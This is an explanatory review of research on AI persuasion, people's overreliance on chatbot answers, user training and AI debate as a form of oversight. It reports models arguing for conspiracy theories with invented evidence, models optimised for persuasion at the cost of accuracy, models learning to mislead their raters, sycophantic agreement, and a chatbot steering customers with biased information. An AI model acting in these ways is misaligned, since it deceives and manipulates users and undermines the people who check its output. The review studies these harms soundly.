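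The results do not show that falsehoods persuade better than facts. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. The researchers also told one model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive, but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the evidence favours the view that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims.

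Two ways of training the open-source models had opposite effects on accuracy. In one, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the listener's mind most, and the system sent that reply. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In the other, the models learned to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations, which raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasion about the same. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that models can learn to mislead the people who rate their answers. Choosing replies by their predicted effect on opinion targets persuasion more directly than training on ratings does.

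### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models are more persuasive than skilled human advocates. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. In the three experiments on political opinion, leading models were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders.

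| Human persuaders | Opinion shift they achieved (points) | Models' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the model and see what it would have written in their place. Their results improved by only one point, which could have been chance.

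Speed seems to explain most of the models' advantage. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When limited to human length and speed, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion more closely than the number of accurate claims did.

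The participants were largely unable to tell which claims were accurate. Their sense that the other party had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of inaccurate claims. Inaccurate claims were as closely linked as accurate ones to feeling that they had learned a lot. The participants had come to have a conversation rather than to check claims, so the result describes ordinary reading better than it describes what a careful reader with a search engine could do.

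When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But people often act on a text soon after reading it. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children straight after the conversation. A model increased the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

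### An instruction to use only accurate information

These experiments could not show whether a true conclusion is easier to argue for than a false one, because many political opinions are neither true nor false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied that question with 3,996 American adults in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

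When allowed to invent evidence, the standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against one. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than other participants rated the arguments against them, possibly because each had chosen a theory they already found partly credible, so arguments for it supported what they already partly believed.

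One result suggested that truth had an advantage. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, 16% of participants who heard arguments against a theory changed their rating by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one.

In another experiment, Costello and colleagues removed the permission to invent evidence and told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and those arguments raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Its arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points.

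Part of the improvement came from the model not following its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its persuasive effect was still 64% of what it had been earlier.

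It did this mostly with true statements, emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by about 5 points under the new instruction and by 11.5 points without it. These results support Li and colleagues' argument about selective accounts.

The size of the instruction's effect is uncertain. The researchers withdrew the permission to invent and added the demand for accuracy at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. They also compared groups recruited at different times, with average ages of 59 and 48, and describe the analysis as exploratory.

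An instruction also protects readers only if the person who sets up the system wants to protect them. Safeguards built into the model would be harder to remove, but they varied widely when Costello and colleagues next tested four leading models, again allowing them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory even when instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The share of false claims in their arguments ranged from 41% for Claude to 89% for Gemini.

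Immediate corrections worked well. After the conversations promoting a theory, a second model told participants which claims had been false, and their belief in the theory fell below its starting level. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction. Readers outside an experiment seldom get such a correction, let alone within minutes.

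People were more cautious about what they would say in public. Arguments against a theory cut the share of participants who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguments for a theory raised that share by 9 points at most. The posts were hypothetical, but the result suggests that people apply a stricter standard to statements made under their own name. Rules that hold signatories responsible for a text rely on the same caution.

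### Scepticism, verification and reliance

Institutions need to know more than whether people believe an AI's answer, because people can act on an answer they only half believe. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. Trust makes it more likely, but so does a wish to save time or reduce the workload.

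Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, further divide the process into scepticism, verification and reliance. They discuss chatbots that a company, hospital or employer offers to provide information on its behalf. Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that she can claim a refund after her flight. Scepticism means recognising that the answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification means comparing it with another source, such as the airline's published policy. Reliance means letting the answer affect her decision, for example by buying the ticket.

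Each of these can occur without the others. The passenger may doubt the answer and buy the ticket anyway because she is in a hurry, or she may reject the answer without looking anything up. She may also try to check the answer but read the wrong page of the policy, so Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording attempted and successful checks separately.

Their paper reviews earlier research, and its main finding is that none of the 18 studies in its summary table examined reliance, verification and scepticism together. All 18 examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. Most used quizzes, simulated advice or search tasks, and very few involved an organisation's own chatbot. The research can therefore show that people follow wrong answers but seldom at which step they went wrong, which an organisation needs to know to choose a remedy. A warning might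 help customers who suspect nothing, but customers who already have doubts and no time to act on them need an easier way to check.

In one of the reviewed studies, Liu and colleagues recorded how 77 participants worked on a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan, and inserted plausible false information into the model's answers. The participants who relied on the model most copied whole paragraphs and skipped the early step of understanding the task. They also accepted false information after hesitating over it, which suggests some had doubts but did not act on them.

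People can also fail to benefit from correct answers. In a study by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. On their own, the models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their ordinary sources of information. A measure that makes readers more suspicious in general could widen this gap.

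### Wrong advice in mammography

The best-known test of whether professionals resist bad advice is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, and graded each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

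Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy at every level of experience. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8%. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These figures should not be used to predict errors in a clinic, because the advice was simulated, far more of it was wrong than in systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the result. The experiment does not show that such systems do more harm than good, since a tool can improve results overall and still mislead users in the cases it gets wrong. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 participants, in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

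A tool can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% when alone but only 39% with the AI. A checking tool that flags doubtful sentences could have the same effect if its users assume that unmarked sentences are sound.

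The same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Labeling advice as AI-generated may therefore offer little protection.

A newer experiment found that expertise protected more strongly against wrong AI estimates. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and in 45.3% when it was wrong. Residents who had completed a breast-imaging rotation did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively.

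The task may explain why this result differs from the earlier one. These residents read written descriptions of the findings rather than images, and the wrong estimates differed from the sound ones by between 33 and 80 percentage points. A trained reader could see that such an estimate contradicted the report. The experiment was also small. The most alarming result, a fall from 92% to 48% among early-stage residents looking at malignant cases, was a change from 23 correct decisions out of 25 to 12. Even so, in both experiments less experienced readers were more easily misled, so an organisation that has junior staff check machine output may be relying on the people least likely to notice its errors.

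### Warnings, highlighting, sources and explanations

Screen design might prompt readers to check answers they are slow to suspect. A general warning is the most common measure, but it has the weakest evidence behind it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no significant difference to whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. When Spearing and colleagues discredited AI as a source in advance, participants became more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims influenced them as much as before. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help readers decide which one to check.

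Bo, Wan and Anderson compared three measures in an experiment with 400 people, who answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated quantities from images. Some participants saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw highlighting on words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and others had to work out the answer from advice that only implied it. Each measure reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the task. But the measures generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad, and some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

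Making readers rely less on all answers, right or wrong, can do more harm than good. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and a new design makes readers reject one answer in five regardless of quality. They avoid two errors and lose 18 good answers. The design is worth having only if readers look up what they reject, or if an error does at least nine times as much harm as losing a good answer.

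Links to sources seem to do better. In a large experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the accompanying explanation visibly contradicted itself. Explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it any easier to judge. But citations are also one of the ways models imitate experts, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, so a link can reassure readers who never open it without making them any safer.

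Explanations can also reduce overreliance, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found when people solved mazes with simulated AI advice. This is probably because people can check a proposed route by tracing it, which is much easier than solving the maze. Explanations of medical predictions are rarely so easy to check. Many are approximations that a separate method produces afterwards, and Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

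More specific information also looks promising. Cabrera, Perer and Hong told people where an AI system tended to fail, which helped those people find errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. Steyvers and colleagues found that when a model's wording matched its internal confidence, users' confidence in its answers came closer to the model's actual accuracy. Both measures direct attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. The first requires an organisation to test its system thoroughly enough to know where it fails. The second depends on how well the model's internal confidence predicts its errors.

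### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the machine's answer, for instance by having them commit to their own answer first. In an experiment on nutrition decisions, which Blanchard and colleagues include in their review, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such designs can reduce overreliance. Someone who has already written down an answer can see at once where the machine's answer differs and is worth checking.

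The same commitment could make people cling to a wrong answer. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, and half of the physicians used GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians may have stuck to their first diagnosis and dismissed correct suggestions, though they did not test this. If so, answering first would protect people from some of the model's errors but also lead them to reject some of its correct answers.

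Requiring users to do a task before getting help also takes time. That may be acceptable for a diagnosis, where a doctor would form an opinion anyway, but it would remove most of the benefit of asking a model to summarise a 200-page report.

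## Experiments on training users

People could use what they learn in training with any product, whereas a well-designed screen protects them only while they are using it. This is one reason schools, employers and legislators often turn to training. Researchers have tested lessons ranging from a four-minute text to a 20-hour course. Most changed how people used a chatbot in some way, but there is much less evidence that they made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

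### Two lessons for school pupils

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short text as training for 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. About half read a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The rest read the same introduction plus an explanation of how the system works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of hallucinations. The shorter text took 0.9 minutes to read on average, and the longer one took 4.3. The pupils then worked through eight maths puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT, and four of the answers were wrong.

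The trained pupils, who had read the longer text, accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. They rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. Over the whole test, the average trained pupil accepted about 0.3 fewer wrong answers and rejected about 0.7 more correct ones. The trained pupils still reported learning more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, so the lesson would have looked successful if judged only by their feedback.

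Pupils who rejected a wrong answer usually did not find the right one. Across both groups, pupils rejected wrong answers 69 times and then picked the correct solution from the four remaining options 22 times, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The puzzles came from a competition for pupils four or five years younger, but the only way to check an answer was to solve the puzzle.

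An experiment with 36 people could easily miss a moderate benefit. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments, by Chiang and Yin and by Morrill and Noetel, in which a short text did reduce overreliance on other kinds of AI advice.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged about 13 to 15 learned how language models write and why they fail, then practised in small groups. They predicted whether a prompt would produce a useful answer, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers had left important information out of half the prompts without telling the pupils.

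The workshop group accepted 51.5% of the vague prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. They used the well-written prompts almost as often as the other pupils did, so they showed little of the general suspicion seen in Estonia. Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, compared with 10.3 for the other pupils.

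Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes to fit the school timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. They also excluded 27 workshop pupils who missed the test session. The study is further limited because recognising a vague prompt differs from recognising a false answer. A pupil may be able to tell that a reply is too general but not that it is wrong, and the workshop neither taught nor tested checking facts against outside sources.

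The pupils also filled in questionnaires about their attitudes to AI and how they monitor their own thinking, but their answers did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did. Together with the Estonian result, this is a reason to evaluate training by watching what people do afterwards, because asking them what they learned can give very different results.

### A role-play lesson against persuasion

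*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who understand how a language model learns can better resist a persuasive one. In an online lesson of about 15 minutes, participants played the part of a model in training. They predicted the next token in a text, then imitated example answers, and finally chose between acceptable replies based on which would earn the higher reward. Some of the examples showed manipulation, flattering personal detail or emotional appeals. A comparison group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

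Afterwards, each of the 274 American participants talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means, without naming a cause. The third helped people choose a hotel and promoted certain hotels as "Featured".

The role-play lesson lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the untrained participants gave in, about 37% of the trained ones would. The estimate is imprecise, and the reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%. Participants also knew that no real money would leave their accounts, and they encountered the chatbot soon after the lesson, so the effect on a real request weeks later could be much smaller.

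The chatbots persuaded fewer people in the trained group than in the comparison group in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that such general resistance could also make people ignore good advice, but they see some signs of better judgement. Among participants who agreed to pay, the trained group offered more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause. The trained group also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the comparison group did.

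The hotel ratings also have a less encouraging explanation, because the chatbot was steering customers, most often with biased information, and people who had learned to recognise manipulation might have been expected to trust it less. It is also unclear why the lesson worked. Participants rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards, but people who rated themselves higher were no harder to persuade.

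### Training against sycophancy

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tried to teach people to get independent advice from a model that tends to agree with them. In each of several imaginary survival scenarios, 60 participants with little chatbot experience ranked items on their own, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. They completed two scenarios before the training and two after it, and the researchers compared their rankings with those of experts.

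The least knowledgeable users, who most needed correction, tended to get the worst advice from the model. Participants who started with more wrong items got more wrong items back, and the more of their errors the model repeated, the worse their final rankings were.

All participants watched a short video about AI and sycophancy. Twenty-eight of them, the comparison group, then learned general rules for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask the model for criticism and request evidence. For these 32, the odds that the model would put a wrong item in exactly the position the user had given it fell by 74% relative to the comparison group.

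But the model repeated the wrong items themselves as often as before, and the final rankings were no more accurate. Part of the improvement in positions may also be a return towards the average, because before the training the model had followed the order of wrong items more closely in the specially trained group than in the other. The comparison group had also heard about sycophancy, so the experiment tested the effect of the extra advice, not the benefit of learning about the problem in the first place.

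Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that a model may repeat a user's items simply because words already in the conversation are more likely to appear again. If so, asking for criticism may not be enough, and users would do better to keep their answer out of the conversation, though they could still write it down before asking. The experiment did not test that approach, because participants discussed their rankings with the model.

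### Doctors with 20 hours of training

A few minutes of teaching may be too little. In a trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned in *Trust or Verify?*, all 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of them saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

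*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases for the doctors who received the flawed advice and 90.5% for the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

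The 14-point gap is an average over all six cases, and both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the doctors given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three, a large loss for people who had spent 20 hours learning about the tool.

The trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled, but not whether their training helped, because every doctor had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost 50 points on the altered cases, which would mean the course helped considerably, or the same 28 points as the trained doctors.

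Some of the gap may also come from correct advice helping the better-scoring group, rather than from errors misleading the other group. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows why a group without advice is useful. In the study, 13 Spanish family doctors carried out 260 simulated consultations. When the AI system's suggestion was wrong, doctors who could not see it still gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% for doctors who could see it. The difference could be due to chance.

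To separate these effects, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give some doctors in each group sound advice, some flawed advice and some none. The training would have worked if flawed advice hurt the trained doctors less than the untrained ones and sound advice helped them at least as much.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, this one with a comparison group that received no AI advice. Doctors with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those using only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 had made no clear difference, and Cusacovich and colleagues note that newer evidence suggests the benefits may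 depend on structured training.

That is possible, but the two trials differ in much more than training. The Pakistani doctors without a model scored far below the 74% that their counterparts scored in Goh's trial, so a model had more room to help. All the Pakistani doctors had taken the course, so the result again measures the value of access to a model, not the value of the course.

Other measures can also help users who have already been trained. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, on-screen accuracy ratings raised the scores of doctors with AI training by 7.6 points when half of the recommendations contained errors.

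Training would have to teach users to recognise when advice has helped. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports on 185 medical students who solved cases before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. They seem to have noticed that the AI changed their minds, but not whether the change made them more accurate.

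### Lower trust as a measure of success

Several studies measure only what people say about their trust or intentions. *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (Islam, Akgun and Billah, 2026) followed 42 undergraduates through a course in which they repeatedly used a small language model for data visualisation. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group was told to work out their own approach before consulting the model, another could consult it at any time but had to evaluate its output against course materials, and the third could use it freely.

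By the end, the students who reasoned first rated the model least credible, and those who used it freely rated it most credible. The ratings from the group that had to check the output fell in between and did not differ significantly from either of the others. This is a little surprising, because most courses try to teach checking. However, Islam and colleagues measured trust only by survey and did not count the errors students caught. They also chose a weak model because its mistakes would be easy to see. Students who learn caution from frequent mistakes may become less cautious when they move to a product that seldom makes them.

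Lessons can also try to change which questions people ask. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, showed Australian adults without a university education either an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Their analysis covered 592 people. On a five-point scale, the average intention to use ChatGPT for riskier questions was 3.12 in the comparison group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. Intentions for less risky questions did not change. This selective caution is more useful than general distrust, though people may not follow their intentions when they are ill and must wait weeks to see a doctor.

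Making users more sceptical of AI does not always improve their decisions. Peters and Scharlau asked people to classify images with an AI system whose advice became worse during the experiment. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* reports that urging participants to be sceptical tended to harm their performance. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a separate study in which AI-literate users overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. That study compared people who already differed in AI literacy, so it does not show that teaching AI literacy causes overconfidence.

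### Lateral reading

Lateral reading is an older method that researchers learned from professional fact-checkers. Readers spend less time studying an unfamiliar website and instead open new tabs to look it up in other sources. They therefore avoid relying on the page's appearance, which is as poor a guide to accuracy as a chatbot's fluency.

The evidence for teaching lateral reading is comparatively good. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* reports on an American school district where teachers gave 271 high-school students six one-hour lessons over three months, while 228 others took their ordinary classes. The students who had the lessons became significantly better at judging the credibility of online content. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021) taught the method in a college civics course, as they report in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading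 instruction*.

A member of the team behind a trial in Lincoln, Nebraska, wrote in Education Week (2023) that lessons nearly doubled students' ability to make wise choices. The same article describes a Canadian study in which seven hours of teaching produced a sixfold increase in the use of fact-checking techniques. Such multiples can make an improvement sound larger than it is if few students checked anything to begin with. For example, a rise from 2% to 12% is sixfold but leaves 88% of students not checking.

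These results come from websites and other online content, and the method needs some changes to work on chatbot answers. A reader can often judge an unfamiliar website by finding out who runs it, but knowing who runs a chatbot is little help in judging whether a particular sentence in its answer is true. The reader has to look up individual claims instead. That should work well for an invented citation or a wrong date, but less well for a selective account.

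Teachers can already find lessons that apply lateral reading to chatbot answers. The Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* is one, and Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a 60-minute version for history and social science classes. A trial could give chatbot answers with known errors to students who have taken such a lesson and to students who have not, then compare how many errors each group catches and how many correct claims it wrongly rejects.

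It should also test them again some months later. Among the trials that compared how taught and untaught people used a chatbot, the longest gap between lesson and test was two days, in the French school. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a survey by Xin and colleagues that followed 372 medical students for 12 months. The survey tracked how their use of AI, AI literacy and critical thinking changed together, but it did not randomly assign a lesson, so it cannot show how long the effects of teaching last.

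### A legal duty to train

European law required training before there was much evidence about which kinds work. Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. They must take account of what the staff already know and the setting in which the system will be used. The article sets no minimum number of hours and requires no test.

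In November 2025 the European Commission proposed softening this duty in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act and other digital laws. The draft replaced companies' direct obligation with a requirement for the Commission and member states to encourage AI literacy. Neither version makes clear whether the training has to change what staff do.

None of these trials studied employees whose companies had trained them to comply with Article 4, so they provide no estimate of the article's effect. They do show how a company could comply formally but gain little. It could easily distribute a four-minute text and record having done so, and staff might well report that they had learned something, as the Estonian pupils did even though they rejected correct answers more often.

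An employer with several offices could measure the effect at modest cost by training a randomly chosen half of them first. It could then give staff in every office the same documents, some with planted errors, and repeat the exercise six months later before training the rest. Courts that order lawyers to take courses after they file invented citations also rely on training without data on whether those lawyers check their sources more carefully afterwards.

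## Experiments on adversarial review

Adversarial review assigns someone else to challenge an answer, whereas training leaves each reader to doubt it alone. Committees, armies and intelligence agencies used such methods long before language models existed, but seldom tested them. Researchers have since run more careful experiments on debates between models. The debates helped judges most when the debaters could show them evidence the judges had not seen.

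### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A devil's advocate argues against a group's view because somebody assigned the role. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two other people shared their preference for a low sum. In some groups, another member argued for a high sum. Some participants believed this was the member's true opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked for it. The arguments were identical, and the researchers had written them in advance.

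In an experiment measuring the number and quality of solutions people proposed, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that real dissent did better than every version of devil's advocacy they tried, in which the dissent was assigned. Their paper, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, also notes that a devil's advocate in an earlier study seemed mainly to make people think of more support for their original view. The Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* offers the explanation that nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending.

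These experiments measured how people thought, not whether they answered factual questions correctly. An assigned critic may be enough to find an invented citation, because anyone can confirm the objection whether or not the critic believes it.

In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocacy with dialectic inquiry, in which the critics also propose a rival plan. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. The study included only 25 groups, and because all of them used one of the two methods, it cannot show whether either is better than ordinary discussion.

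### Red teams, intelligence analysis and adversarial collaboration

A red team attacks a plan or a computer system as a real opponent would. It can prove that a weakness exists, but a team that finds nothing may have missed one. Reports of these exercises also rarely include a comparison group doing an ordinary review, so readers cannot tell how much the adversarial approach added.

American intelligence agencies tightened their rules after wrongly concluding in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which contains their analytic standards, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, express uncertainty and consider alternatives. Readers can then see which source a conclusion depends on and challenge it.

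Analysts also learn structured techniques such as the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they list the plausible explanations, mark which evidence contradicts each one and favour the one with the least evidence against it. When David Mandel and two colleagues tested this technique in 2018, analysts who used it were slightly less accurate than those who used no set method. Combining several analysts' estimates improved accuracy substantially. The experiment covered only one kind of task, but its results are a reason not to assume that a method works because it is systematic.

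Scientists who disagree sometimes design or analyse a study together, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above a certain income, but Matthew Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. In 2023 they analysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and found that happiness levelled off only among roughly the least happy fifth of people. The two really disagreed, and both could see all the evidence. But people tend to write about collaborations that succeeded, so such examples are weak evidence of how often the method settles a dispute.

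### The theory of debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise models that know more than the people judging them. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Only one side can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

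A counting game shows why this might be so. Suppose Alice tells a judge how many prime numbers there are below about a million, which is too many for the judge to count. Bob thinks the total is wrong, so Alice must give a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. They keep dividing the disputed half in the same way. After about 20 divisions, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Alice cannot win with a false total if Bob always picks a half whose count is wrong.

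Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing time and memory they require. A judge who can do only quick calculations can check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. The same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, by judging a debate. The result assumes perfect play and a judge who never makes a mistake.

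The assumption about lies fails if the honest side cannot find the flaw. Bob must be able to tell which half of Alice's count is wrong. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original theory required the honest side to have an unrealistic amount of computing power. They designed rules that let an honest side with manageable computing power win against an opponent with far more. Ordinary arguments are harder to divide into checkable steps. A dishonest debater may build one so long and tangled that the honest side knows it contains an error but cannot locate it.

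The assumption also fails if no evidence can settle the matter. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which two sides can't usefully debate if neither can show the coin. They also worry that judges will believe what they want to hear or fail to understand a technical refutation.

"AI Safety via Debate" first tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a program as the judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels chosen at random. In the debates, two other programs saw the whole image. The honest one named the correct digit, the other named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a total of six pixels to the judge. The honest program won on 88.9% of images. This comparison overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge had to choose among ten digits without debate but only two with it. When the judge could choose any digit after the debate,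 the honest program won on 74.4% of images.

### Quoting from a source the judge cannot see

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the first strong result with language models as debaters. The judge saw a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, but not the story itself. Two copies of a model could read the story, and each argued for one of the answers over three rounds. A program marked quotations as verified if they exactly matched the story, and the judge was supposed to trust only those.

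The same procedure could detect when a draft cites a real source for a claim the source does not support. Suppose a draft says that new bus lanes reduced accidents in a city, and cites a long report. The model defending the claim quotes the report's statement that collisions fell by 18% in the year after the lanes opened. The opposing model quotes a later page, which gives a fall of 20% on similar streets without bus lanes. The program confirms both quotations. The defender replies that traffic grew faster on the streets with lanes, but cannot quote anything to support this, which the opponent points out. The judge decides that the report does not support the claim.

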